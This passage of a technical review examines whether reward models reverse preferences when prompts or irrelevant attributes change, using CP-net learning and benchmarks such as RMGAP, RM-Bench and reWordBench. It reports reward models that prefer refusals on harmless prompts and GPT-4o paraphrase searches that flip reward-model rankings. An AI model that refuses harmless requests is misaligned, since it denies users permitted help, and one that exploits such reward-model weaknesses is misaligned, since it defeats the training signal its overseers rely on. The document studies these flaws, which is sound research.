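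If the model had instead preferred the unhedged version in context 4, the two results for wrong answers would differ. Contexts 3 and 4 differ in length and format, so one more comparison would show whether length or format is the second parent.

### How many comparisons the algorithm needs

The total number of comparisons is at most about nU + e log₂ n, where n is the number of attributes, U is the number of contexts in the universal set, and e is the number of arrows in the network. For ten attributes with up to two parents each, a network without cycles has at most 17 arrows, and finding each takes at most four comparisons, so the total is at most 60 + 68 = 128. With at most one parent each, the total is at most 20 + 36 = 56, and Alanazi and colleagues prove that any method restricted to such comparisons needs at least 20 in the worst case. The reduction in comparisons shrinks as the limit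 on parents rises, because a universal set for k parents contains at least 2^k contexts.

*Learning Conditional Preference Networks* (Koriche and Zanuttini, 2010) describes an algorithm that starts from an empty network and corrects its mistakes. The algorithm proposes a network, and the user either accepts it or gives a counterexample, which is a comparison that the network gets wrong. If the counterexample conflicts with an existing line, the algorithm uses binary search to find a missing parent. In the paper's example, a household robot learning what its owner likes to wear in the evening needs two questions to find which of the other five items affects her choice of shirt.

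This method needs at most one more proposal than the number of lines and arrows in the final network, and at most e⌈log₂ n⌉ chosen comparisons. It suits problems with many irrelevant attributes, because it never has to test an attribute that no counterexample involves. Koriche and Zanuttini also prove that a learner can't learn these networks efficiently from counterexamples alone, so it has to choose some comparisons itself. A reward model can't inspect a proposed network, but a tester can look for counterexamples among pairs of responses that the model has already scored.

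### When some answers are wrong

A single wrong answer can add a false arrow, because the search by halving always returns an attribute. If 5% of answers are wrong at random, an attribute with no parents will give conflicting results across its six contexts about 26% of the time.

Alanazi and colleagues study a harder case, in which an adversary chooses the wrong answers and repeating a question always gives the same answer. If one of n attributes has k parents, only 2^(n−1−k) comparisons provide information about each row of its table. An adversary who can corrupt that many answers can make the row impossible to learn. With ten attributes and two parents, this takes 128 wrong answers out of 5,120.

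If the wrong answers are more spread out, the tester can replace each answer with a majority vote over the n − 1 comparisons whose contexts differ from the original in one attribute. At most k of these comparisons change a parent, so most of their correct answers should match the correct answer to the original comparison. For ten attributes with up to two parents each, Alanazi and colleagues guarantee the right network if no group of nine votes contains more than one wrong answer. If the source says "I don't know" instead of giving wrong answers, each group can contain up to four of these. Voting on every answer makes the test about nine times as long.

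Scoring the same text again doesn't correct a reward model's error either, but the tester can write new versions of both responses. If incidental wording makes 5% of comparisons wrong, taking the majority result from three independently written pairs reduces the error rate to 0.7%. The chance of a false conflict across six contexts then falls from 26% to about 4%.

The tester can also decide each arrow with a hypothesis test. Alanazi and colleagues cite earlier work that used this approach to learn CP-nets from noisy examples. For a reward model, the tester could score many two-by-two sets that cross hedging with correctness, and draw an arrow only if Gail and Simon's test finds a reversal. Ten attributes have 90 possible arrows, so the tester would have to correct for the number of tests, and should mark an arrow as undecided where the test had too little power. Testing one parent at a time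 could miss the dependence in the shirt example, where neither garment has an effect when averaged over the colours of the other.

*Online learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from noisy data* (2017) describes a method that updates a network as answers arrive. The method chooses which attribute's preference to make conditional next using the Hoeffding bound, which limits how far an observed average is likely to be from the true one. Under this bound, 185 independent choices are enough to put the observed share within 10 percentage points of the true share with at least 95% probability.

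*Learning Conditional Preference Networks from Inconsistent Examples* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2014) uses optimization instead of hypothesis tests. The examples are called inconsistent because a chain of preferences can lead from an outcome back to itself. The method gives each example a weight and finds a consistent network that agrees with a subset of the examples whose total weight is as large as possible. It first builds a graph of preferences between whole outcomes, and ten binary attributes give 1,024 outcomes.

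### Using a reward model as the source of answers

Comparing two responses with a reward model requires a score for each, and with n attributes, each score can be used in n comparisons, one for each attribute. Scoring 32 responses is therefore enough to make all 80 comparisons for five attributes, and scoring 1,024 is enough to make all 5,120 for ten. CP-net researchers try to keep the number of questions small because people find them tiring or intrusive. Reward model scores take little compute and are repeatable, so a tester with ten attributes could skip the query algorithm and score every combination.

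Writing the responses takes more work. Covering all 1,024 combinations of ten attributes for 50 prompts would require 51,200 responses, about as many as the film-review rewrites Reber and colleagues bought for about $60. Twenty attributes would require more than a million responses per prompt, so the tester would need a query algorithm.

An LLM judge that compares responses in pairs produces no scores to reuse, so fewer comparisons mean lower costs. The judge may also have no preference between two responses. To allow for this, Alanazi and colleagues ask the judge about each pair in both directions, which doubles the number of questions, and record no preference if it judges neither response better. A tester who shows each pair in both orders already collects two verdicts, but if they disagree, the judge might just favour whichever response comes first.

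The algorithms assume that every attribute can be set exactly, which is not true of text. Some combinations may be impossible, such as a one-sentence answer with a ten-item list. Others may be possible but hard to write without changing something else, and one badly written response can affect ten comparisons.

The graph also depends on which attributes the tester names. In the shirt example, suppose the person also prefers black to white for both jacket and trousers. If the attributes are jacket colour and trouser colour, the shirt has two parents. If they are jacket colour and whether the trousers match the jacket, the shirt has only one parent, but the preference about matching now depends on the jacket, because black trousers match a black jacket and clash with a white one. Both graphs describe the same preferences, so an arrow shows how a preference varies under one description and doesn't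 reveal a mechanism inside the model.

A tester also has to divide attributes such as length into categories. Yaman and desJardins allow a single break point, such as the 50 dollars at which their auctioneer's preferred method of payment changes. A tester who compared only 20-dollar and 40-dollar payments would miss this dependence. Similarly, "brief" and "long" answers could fall on the same side of a reward model's break point. Testing more extreme lengths first, then halving the range between them, would help locate it.

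Some parents, such as a user's request, belong to the prompt rather than the response. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) includes similar parents in a model of human moral judgement by extending CP-nets with variables that describe the scenario.

### Why a single score can produce a cyclic graph

A reward model's scores rank all the responses to a prompt, so its preferences among responses can't form a cycle, but the arrows between attributes can. Suppose a model gives these scores to four responses to the same prompt.

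| | Brief | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 3 | 0 |
| List | 1 | 2 |

The model prefers brief answers when the format is prose and long answers when it is a list. It also prefers prose when the answer is brief and lists when it is long. Each preference depends on the other attribute, so arrows run both ways between length and format, even though the scores rank the responses consistently. Alanazi and colleagues likewise show two cyclic networks that differ in only one table, one consistent and the other inconsistent.

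Both preferences reverse whenever the two highest-scoring responses in a two-by-two set differ in both attributes. Four responses without ties have 24 possible rankings. Neither preference reverses in eight of them, exactly one reverses in another eight, and both reverse in the remaining eight. If the scores were noise and every ranking were equally likely, a third of sets would appear to have arrows in both directions.

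An algorithm that assumes an acyclic network could misrepresent a reward model's preferences if their dependences form a cycle. Alanazi and colleagues prove their results for acyclic networks, but their algorithm searches for each attribute's parents separately, so a tester can run it without that assumption. Ten attributes with at most two parents each could then have up to 20 arrows instead of 17, which raises the maximum number of comparisons from 128 to 140.

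A cycle also makes the best response harder to find. In an acyclic network, one can start with the attributes that have no parents, choose their best values and work down the arrows. In the table, neither attribute can be settled first. Changing either attribute of the long list lowers the score. Someone who changed one attribute at a time, and kept only changes that raised the score, would therefore never get from the long list to the brief prose answer, which scores higher.

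Taking the majority preference across several prompts for each comparison can create real cycles, just as combining raters' rankings can. Mapping each prompt separately and then counting how often each arrow appears avoids this problem.

Searches up to October 2026 found no published study that recovered a CP-net from a neural reward model. *CPMetric* (2018) trains neural networks to estimate the distance between known CP-nets. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) breaks an overall preference score into named features that a language model rates, but it doesn't map how the preference over one feature depends on the others. If a model of this kind adds the features with fixed weights, it can't represent a preference over one feature that reverses depending on another.

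## Do reward models reverse their preference when the prompt calls for it?

Reward models reverse their preference in many of the cases where the prompt calls for it, but fail to in many others. The clearest tests compare the same two responses under two prompts that require opposite choices. A model that prefers the same response under both prompts gets exactly one of the two comparisons right.

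### An early test with paired contexts

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Reasonable Preference Reversal dataset. GPT-4 Turbo wrote its more than 20,000 examples. They come in pairs that share a prompt and two responses but differ in context. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response discusses nutrition and history, and the other the economics of the pizza industry. The context is either a criterion, which names the features that matter, or a scenario, such as a student preparing for a business competition.

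Without a context, every model agreed with the labels about half the time. UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, agreed with the labels 87.6% of the time when the prompt included the criterion and 77.3% when it included the scenario. People who checked samples of 100 agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% for scenarios. People found the scenarios almost as clear as the criteria, but UltraRM made fewer of the required reversals when given scenarios.

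Further training raised another reward model's agreement on scenarios from 74.9% to 96.2%, though the training examples came from the same source as the test. Agreement rose less, from 67.9% to 78.7%, on a separate dataset where a developer's standing instructions supplied the context.

Pitis and colleagues also tried a blunter instruction, which asked for bad examples and told the models to rate poor responses higher. They tested it on a sample from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The instruction lowered UltraRM's agreement with users' choices only from 77.1% to 71.9%. Reversing every preference would have lowered it to 22.9%. GPT-4 Turbo came much closer to a full reversal, which would have lowered its agreement from 72.0% to 28.0%. Its agreement fell to 39.3%.

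### RMGAP: four responses and four requests

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, extended the design from two responses to four. They built each test item as follows.

1. They took a prompt from an existing collection of chat, writing, reasoning or safety prompts.
2. They chose four styles, each a combination of five attributes: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each attribute had five levels, and any two styles differed by at least eight levels in total. A language model wrote one response in each style.
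3. A language model read all four responses and wrote a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which that response would be the best choice.
4. A language model paraphrased each new prompt twice.

Two responses explain what "armed robbery" means. The first is a terse legal definition, for a prompt from someone drafting documents for a criminal case. The second is a long, chatty explanation, for a prompt from someone who has to explain the crime to teenagers at a safety workshop.

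The benchmark has 1,097 items, with 4,388 responses and 13,164 prompts. Zhou and Li tested 24 model configurations, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Eight were ordinary reward models, and fourteen were general language models that scored or ranked the responses in various ways. The other two derived scores from language models trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on people's choices without a separate reward model.

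Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the response that fits the prompt scores higher than one of the other three. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the best result, 69.97%. Best-of-four accuracy is the share of prompts for which the fitting response scores highest of the four. Qwen3-235B, a large general language model that ranked all four responses at once, had the best result, 49.27%. Skywork's model was just behind at 49.16%.

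### What an accuracy of 70% implies

Take any two responses to the same item, A and B. A should win under the prompt written for A, and B should win under the prompt written for B. If there are no ties, three results are possible:

- The model gets both comparisons right, which is a correct reversal (share c).
- It gets both wrong, which is a reversal in the wrong direction (share w).
- It prefers the same response under both prompts and so gets one right (share n).

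Accuracy is c + n/2, and the three shares add up to 1. Substituting n = 1 − c − w gives

2 × accuracy − 1 = c − w

A model that ignores the prompt never reverses its preference, so its accuracy is 50%. For the best model, the share of correct reversals minus the share of wrong ones (c − w) is about 40%. If it never reversed in the wrong direction, it reversed correctly on 40% of pairs and kept the same preference on the other 60%. If it always reversed, it did so correctly on 70% of pairs and wrongly on 30%. Accuracy alone therefore only shows that c is between about 40% and 70%. Reversals caused by noise are equally likely to be right or wrong, so on average they cancel out of c − w.

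The formula also makes differences between models easier to interpret. The reward model Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM had an accuracy of 62.68%, so by the formula its correct reversals exceeded its wrong ones by about 25 percentage points. A DPO-trained model from the same family had an accuracy of 55.38%, which gives a gap of about 11 points.

A model that ignores the prompt picks the same response under all four prompts and is right once, so its best-of-four accuracy is 25%. The best result was 49.27%. At that accuracy, a developer who generated one response in each style and kept the highest-scoring one would get the style that suits the user about half the time.

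The formula doesn't hold when there are ties. In one method, a language model gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10, so ties are common. Zhou and Li count a tie as an error, so a model that gave every response a 7 would have an accuracy of 0%, not 50%. If t is the share of comparisons that are ties, the share ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order is 2 × accuracy − 1 + t. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an accuracy of only 30.00% with this method. If at least 40% of its comparisons were ties, it ranked responses in the right order at least as often as in the wrong order.

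### The same request in other words

The two paraphrases of each prompt test whether a model's ranking depends on how the user words the request. Zhou and Li call a model consistent on a request if it puts all four responses in the same order under all three wordings. The table gives results for six configurations. The third column is twice the accuracy, minus 100 percentage points.

| Model and method | Pairwise accuracy | Correct minus wrong reversals | Best-of-four accuracy | Consistency |
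|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (reward model) | 69.97% | 40 points | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B (ranks all four) | 69.77% | 40 points | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (ranks all four) | 67.83% | 36 points | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (probability of answering "YES, good") | 66.81% | 34 points | 43.82% | 34.58% |
| Qwen3-235B (scores from 1 to 10) | 58.08% | unknown because of ties | 34.61% | 40.01% |
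| DeepSeek-V3.2 (scores from 1 to 10) | 52.51% | unknown because of ties | 29.15% | 42.26% |

Four responses have 24 possible orders, so random ranking would be consistent once in 576 requests, or 0.17% of the time. A reward model that ignored the prompt would be consistent 100% of the time. No configuration was consistent more than 60.4% of the time. RM-Mistral-7B had a pairwise accuracy of 50.01%, the same as a model that ignores prompts. Its rankings must have changed with the prompt, since they were not always consistent, but the changes were unrelated to which response the prompt called for.

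This measure of consistency is strict, because swapping the two worst responses counts as a failure even if the best one stays first. It may also be unfair to models that rank all four responses at once. Zhou and Li suggest that ranking in one step makes these models sensitive to small changes in the prompt. But Zhou and Li also shuffled the responses before showing them to the model, so some of the inconsistency could come from their order.

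The same scores could also provide a noise baseline for the reversals, because they show how often two responses switch order when only the wording of the request changes.

### Which attribute caused the reversal?

RMGAP's responses differ in several attributes at once, so any of these could cause a reversal, and length is the most obvious candidate. Responses at the tersest level average 528 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 1,117 at the most verbose level. Responses with the most rigorous structure are also about a third longer than those with the loosest. A reward model that detected only whether a prompt called for a long or short answer would get many comparisons right without responding to formality or technicality.

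The right answers are also less certain than in Pitis and colleagues' data. Language models wrote the responses and prompts and screened them for quality. Zhou and Li then inspected a random 20% of the items, but they didn't measure how often people would choose the intended response. An accuracy of 70% would be more impressive if people reached 80% than if they reached 97%.

### Reversing a user's past choices

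A prompt can also convey a preference through examples. Some personalized reward models, which score responses for a particular user, receive that user's past choices in the prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether these models respond to what the user chose. Each prompt contained four earlier comparisons, with one response labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The researchers swapped the labels in some comparisons without changing the responses' text, then checked whether the model changed its choice between two new responses.

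The users were simulated, so the right answer could be worked out. In one dataset, for example, one user always prefers the more helpful response and another the more honest one. Wang and colleagues kept a swap only if every simulated user who fitted the new labels would prefer the other new response. The flip rate, which is the share of initially correct choices that changed after such a swap, averaged only 14.05% across three datasets and two small language models (about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters).

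Some of these flips may be noise, because the experiment didn't measure how often choices flip after swaps that should leave them unchanged. The low rate is also less surprising because the models had learned little about the users. The models' accuracy on new comparisons was between 51% and 60%, so many of the initially correct choices were probably lucky guesses.

The models did use the examples in some way, since including past choices raised the smaller model's accuracy on one dataset's training comparisons from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as the questions a user had asked before, rather than on the responses the user had chosen. Telling the smaller model to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help. The flip rate rose from 6.8% to 9.0% on one dataset but fell from 20.8% to 8.2% on another.

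Wang and colleagues' own method, P-TTT, uses each past choice to adjust some of the model's weights. The adjustment adds a term for the chosen response and subtracts one for the rejected response, so swapping all the labels reverses its direction. Let M be the margin between two new responses before the adjustment, and d the change in that margin from the past choices. For a simplified model, they prove that the margin is M + d with the original labels and M − d with the swapped ones. The preference therefore reverses only if d is larger in magnitude than M. With M at 0.5, for example, a d of 0.3 gives margins of 0.8 and 0.2, while a d of 0.7 gives 1.2 and −0.2.

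P-TTT's flip rate averaged 77.81%. The method's arithmetic builds in the change of direction, so this figure mainly shows that the adjustments are large enough to outweigh the model's original preferences. The method's accuracy on new comparisons, which ranged from 61% to 75%, is better evidence that the adjustments are usually in the right direction. Multiplying average accuracy by average flip rate gives a rough share of correct reversals, about 52% for P-TTT and 8% for the models with past choices in the prompt.

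Describing the user in words may work better than listing past choices. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write a profile of each of five simulated users from 32 past choices. Adding the profile to the prompt raised their retrained reward model's average agreement with these users from 52.8% to 76.2%. For one user, agreement rose from 31.3% to 76.4%, so the profile must have reversed the model's choice in at least 45% of comparisons. But in Wang and colleagues' experiments, a method that summarized past choices in words was less accurate than one that listed them. Wang and colleagues' models were much smaller than Pitis and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, which may explain the difference.

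### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

Refusal is a common case where a reward model's preference should reverse with the prompt. The model should score a refusal above an answer when the user asks how to make a bomb, but below an answer when the user asks how to kill an enemy in a video game. Both examples come from *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark that scores reward models separately on the two kinds of request.

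*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) uses the same division. It includes 154 harmful prompts and 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, all from the XSTest test set, and reports accuracy on each group. The share of harmless prompts on which the model preferred the refusal is 100% minus its accuracy on that group.

| Model | Prefers refusal, harmful prompts | Prefers refusal, harmless prompts | Difference |
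|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | 97.4% | 6.4% | 91.0 points |
| ArmoRM | 100.0% | 12.8% | 87.2 points |
| UltraRM-13B | 66.2% | 5.2% | 61.0 points |
| StableLM-2-12B-Chat | 91.6% | 43.2% | 48.4 points |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 51.3% | 7.6% | 43.7 points |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 80.5% | 58.4% | 22.1 points |

Starling and ArmoRM reversed on most prompts. Qwen's chat model preferred refusals in both groups, so its usual preference weakened without reversing. Zephyr clearly preferred answers to refusals on harmless prompts, but its 51.3% on harmful ones has a standard error of about four percentage points, so it may have had no overall preference there.

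The result also depends on which harmful prompts a tester uses. UltraRM usually preferred refusals on the harmful XSTest prompts, but on another 100 prompts that asked for dangerous content, it preferred refusals only 18% of the time. If the tester had used those prompts as the harmful group, UltraRM's usual preference would not have reversed.

These comparisons are less controlled than a two-by-two set, because an answer to one question can't serve as an answer to another. *RM-Bench* took the answers to its harmful prompts from a language model without safety training. A refusal could score higher than such an answer partly because the answer is badly written. A tester could at least use the same refusal for both kinds of prompt and have one model write all the answers.

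High safety scores on a newer benchmark don't show whether a reward model's preference reverses with the prompt. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports safety accuracies of 88.1% to 96.9% for the leading models, where guessing would give 25%. But the paper describes each of the 450 safety items as having one response that doesn't comply with the request and three that do. If the non-compliant response is always the right one, a model that preferred every refusal would score perfectly. The safety score would then measure whether a model prefers refusal when refusal is right, but not whether that preference reverses when the request should be answered.

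Some labels may also be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six of the safety items for review. In one, a user asks for a script for an episode of *Game of Thrones*. The benchmark's preferred response refuses on copyright grounds, and a rejected one outlines a short piece of fan fiction. A reward model that correctly scored the outline higher would lose a point. Other requests have no agreed answer because raters disagree about when a model should refuse.

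*Reward Auditor* (2025) tested reward models on altered versions of the safety items in RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, and found that nearly all the models were at high risk of failing. A reward model that correctly reverses its preference on the original prompts may therefore not do so reliably when the input changes slightly.

### Asking for a short or a long answer

Length instructions are a simple way to test whether a reward model reverses its preference when it should. A tester writes a short and a long answer to the same question, both correct, and scores them under two prompts, one asking for at most 50 words and the other for at least 300. Each answer should meet only one of the limits. A program can check the word counts, so there is little doubt about which answer should score higher under each prompt.

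The tester should report results for the two prompts separately, because reward models often already prefer one length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reviews evidence that both people and models tend to favor longer responses. A model with this tendency could do well when the user asks for a long answer even if the instruction has no effect on its preference, so the request for a brief answer is the harder test.

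RewardBench 2 includes a related test of whether reward models prefer a response that follows an instruction a program can check, such as a request to avoid the letter "u". Only one of the four responses follows the instruction. Among the leading models, the best accuracy on this test was 66.3%, and the model with the highest safety score, 96.9%, scored only 37.5%. Malik and colleagues checked that following the instruction had not otherwise made the response worse. The test scores the responses only with the instruction present, so it doesn't measure reversals. Scoring the same four responses without the instruction would show how often it changed the model's choice.

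Attempts to remove length bias can also affect these reversals. A preference for long answers is not always a fault, since users sometimes ask for more detail, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges. Suppose a long answer scores 0.8 points above a brief one when the user asks for a full explanation, and 0.2 points above it when the user asks for one sentence. Subtracting 0.5 from the long answer's score under both prompts changes the effects to +0.3 and −0.3. This leaves the interaction at 0.6 and produces the reversal the prompts call for. A method that reduced the effect of length to zero under each prompt would also remove the interaction, leaving the model with no preference about length even when the user had stated one.

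## Do irrelevant attributes reverse the preferences of reward models?

Irrelevant attributes often change which response a reward model picks, but most published tests don't show whether the preference over any single attribute has reversed. For example, a model can score a long wrong answer above a short correct one even if it prefers correct answers at every length and longer answers regardless of correctness. The invented scores below illustrate the differences between three findings that researchers often report in the same terms. Each row gives one reward model's scores for four answers to the same question.

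| Model | Correct, concise | Correct, detailed | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| D | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

Model A is biased toward detail, which adds 0.3 points to any answer, but both correct answers still outscore both wrong ones. In Model B, detail adds 1.0 point and correctness only 0.5, so the detailed wrong answer outscores the concise correct one. Neither preference reverses, because both models score detailed answers above concise ones that are equally correct, and correct answers above wrong ones that are equally detailed.

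Models C and D show true reversals. Model C scores the concise version higher when the answer is correct and the detailed version higher when it is wrong, although it never ranks a wrong answer above a correct one. Model D scores the correct answer 1.0 point higher than the wrong one when both are concise, but 0.4 points lower when both are detailed.

The distinction affects how a developer can repair the model. Subtracting 1.0 point from every detailed answer would make model B rank both correct answers above both wrong ones. Subtracting any fixed amount from detailed answers cannot repair model D, because it lowers the correct and wrong detailed answers equally.

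### Correct and wrong answers in three styles

*RM-Bench* crosses correctness with style in much this way. It has an acceptable and an unacceptable response to each of 1,327 prompts, each written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. In the chat, math and code sections, the unacceptable response contains an error. GPT-4o removed the formatting from the Markdown versions to make the plain ones, then summarized the plain ones to make the concise ones. In the chat section, the concise responses average 40 tokens and the Markdown ones more than 400.

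Pairing every correct response with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which form a three-by-three table. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the three "easy" comparisons, the same style as the wrong one in the three "normal" comparisons, and the less elaborate style in the three "hard" comparisons. These are some of the original results, from October 2024.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
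|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

Skywork's model had the highest average of the nearly 40 models tested, but its preference still reversed with style. It usually chose the correct response when the styles matched, and the wrong one when the wrong one was more elaborate. On these hard comparisons, it chose the correct response only 28.4% of the time in math and 30.7% in code. The last two models in the table have almost the same average but opposite biases. An elaborate style makes one more likely to choose a wrong response and the other less likely.

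A change of choice like Skywork's need not involve a reversal in the preference over correctness or style. Suppose a correct answer beats a wrong one when both are concise and when both are detailed, but loses the hard comparison, in which the correct answer is concise and the wrong one is detailed. The scores can then have only one order, from highest to lowest: correct and detailed, wrong and detailed, correct and concise, wrong and concise. Correctness and detail both raise the score in every context, as in model B, so neither preference reverses in that set.

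If a model's preference for correctness reversed with style, the correct response would win the normal comparison in one style and lose it in another. The published normal accuracy averages over the three styles, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Skywork's model got 25.3% of normal comparisons wrong, so its preference could have reversed on anywhere from 0% of prompts (if it failed on the same prompts in all three styles) to about 76% (if every failure came from a different prompt).

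Many of these failures could be near-ties. In one example, URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a copy that named the wrong quantum phenomenon. A longer version of the wrong explanation scored 4.66. Because leads can be as small as 0.01, a count of reversals in the preference for correct answers would need a minimum margin or a noise baseline.

The three-by-three table can't show a reversal in the preference over style, because it never compares two correct responses or two wrong ones. Model C would get every comparison right. But a tester who has the six scores behind each table could calculate the effect of style separately for correct and wrong responses. The preference over style may also vary with the task. *RM-Bench* notes that one reward model from the Tulu family strongly preferred code without any explanation, the opposite of the usual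 bias towards longer responses.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) report more recent scores in *DynaCF*, published in June. An 8-billion-parameter model with ordinary Bradley-Terry training scored 49.8% on hard comparisons and 72.2% on average, and their training method raised these to 54.4% and 74.2%. They trained these models for the study, so the scores don't show what the strongest reward models of 2026 can do.

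### Changes that should leave the ranking alone

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered the items of RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. They tested ten leading models, including three language models that chose between the two responses. Accuracy fell under many of the changes, sometimes to below 50%. The reward model with the highest original accuracy was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes.

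Some of the changes apply equally to both responses, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of every text or adding spaces around punctuation. If the model then ranks the worse response higher, an irrelevant context has reversed its preference.

Other changes treat the two responses differently, so a constant bias can explain the result. In RewardBench's math items, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped these formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to 73% in one case. Suppose correctness adds q points and the box adds k. The correct solution leads by q + k before the swap and by q − k after it. If k is larger than q, the model chooses the wrong solution after the swap, even though its preferences for correctness and for the box haven't changed. Wu and colleagues tested both kinds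 of change on code. One test added the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the wrong one, and the other added "bad" to every line of both.

The results are net drops in accuracy, which can understate how often the choice changes because changes from wrong to right cancel changes from right to wrong. The accuracy of a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained themselves fell from 70.6% to 54.1% on RewardBench's harder chat items, so between 16.5% and 75% of its choices changed.

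Ordinary paraphrases lowered the same model's accuracy less than most of the other changes did, by about 5 to 7 percentage points on chat and reasoning items and by 11.8 on safety items. In the RMGAP benchmark, too, rewording only the request often changed how models ranked the responses.

### Paraphrases chosen because they reverse a preference

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports much higher rates for paraphrases. GPT-4o took pairs that a reward model had ranked correctly and reworded both responses until the model preferred the worse one, up to a limit of 15 times.

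| Reward model | Harmlessness pairs: ranked correctly at first | Of these, reversed | TruthfulQA pairs: ranked correctly at first | Of these, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 28.4% | 63.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 28.4% | 64.1% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 14.4% | 60.0% |

The harmlessness pairs come from a dataset of human choices between chatbot replies, and the TruthfulQA pairs contrast a true answer with a false one. The rates show that rewording can reverse many correct rankings, but they don't measure how often an ordinary rewording would, because the search kept going until it succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 3.5% chance of reversing the ranking, 15 attempts would reverse 41% of pairs. But each real attempt built on the last and aimed at a reversal, so 3.5% isn't an estimate of the rate for ordinary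 rewordings either.

The reversal rates count only pairs that the model ranked correctly before any rewording, so they leave out pairs that a rewording would have corrected. They also describe only a minority of the TruthfulQA pairs. The first model initially ranked 28.4% of those pairs correctly and reversed on 63.1% of these, or about 18% of all the pairs.

A reversed ranking also doesn't show which attribute was responsible. GPT-4o reworded the two responses separately, so it could change the tone of one more than the other. In a printed example about drinking, the better reply originally began "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down". The reworded version opened with "Wow" and called alcohol the user's "go-to". If the reward model always gives breezy language lower scores, that could explain why this reply fell below the other. Putting both replies in the same tone would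 test whether the preference between them depends on tone.

### Training models to ignore irrelevant changes

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. If s is the raters' score for response y, and y′ is the paraphrase, the loss for each example is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

The constant α, set to 10, controls how heavily training penalizes a difference between the two scores. Although training used only paraphrases, accuracy also fell less under the other changes.

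| RewardBench section | Ordinary training: original items | Ordinary training: altered items | With penalty: original items | With penalty: altered items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, the penalty reduced the drop in accuracy from about 17 points to 9. More than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original items, and the rest from higher accuracy on the altered ones. On safety, the penalty lowered accuracy on both, so the smaller drop does not mean the model ranked responses better. Accuracy may have fallen there because the training data contained no examples specifically about safety.

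*DynaCF* changes how much each training pair counts. Before training, simple rules create edited versions of the response that raters chose. The rules strip out headings and bullet points, shorten the text, remove repetition or neutralize confident phrases. Fixed rules also avoid the general tidying by a language model that RATE has to cancel out. During training, the current model scores the original and edited versions. If m is the chosen response's lead over the rejected one, and m′ is its lead after an edit, then

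- the margin shift is |m − m′|
- a flip is any case where m′ is below zero

The pair's sensitivity, s, is its average margin shift plus a penalty for the share of edits that produce flips. The pair's weight in the Bradley-Terry loss is the larger of 0.1 and 1 − s. A pair whose only edit reduces the lead from 0.9 to 0.6 gets a weight of 0.7. If an edit removes the lead, the flip penalty reduces the weight further.

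These quantities don't measure reversals in the sense used here. A lead that goes from −0.5 to −0.4 counts as a flip, even though the model preferred the rejected response both times. The margin shift also ignores direction. The average shift from removing bullet points would be 0.3 if they added 0.3 to every response, or if they added 0.3 to half the responses and subtracted 0.3 from the rest. Recording the sign of each shift would distinguish a constant bias from an effect that reverses.

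On *RM-Bench*, DynaCF reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's error rate on hard comparisons from 58.7% to 50.0%, and an 8-billion-parameter model's from 50.2% to 45.6%. Their accuracy on normal comparisons rose by 3.8 and 1.4 points, respectively, while accuracy on easy ones barely changed. The smaller model also gained 2.3 points on RewardBench and 2.6 on RewardBench 2, but the larger one gained only 0.6 and 0.1.

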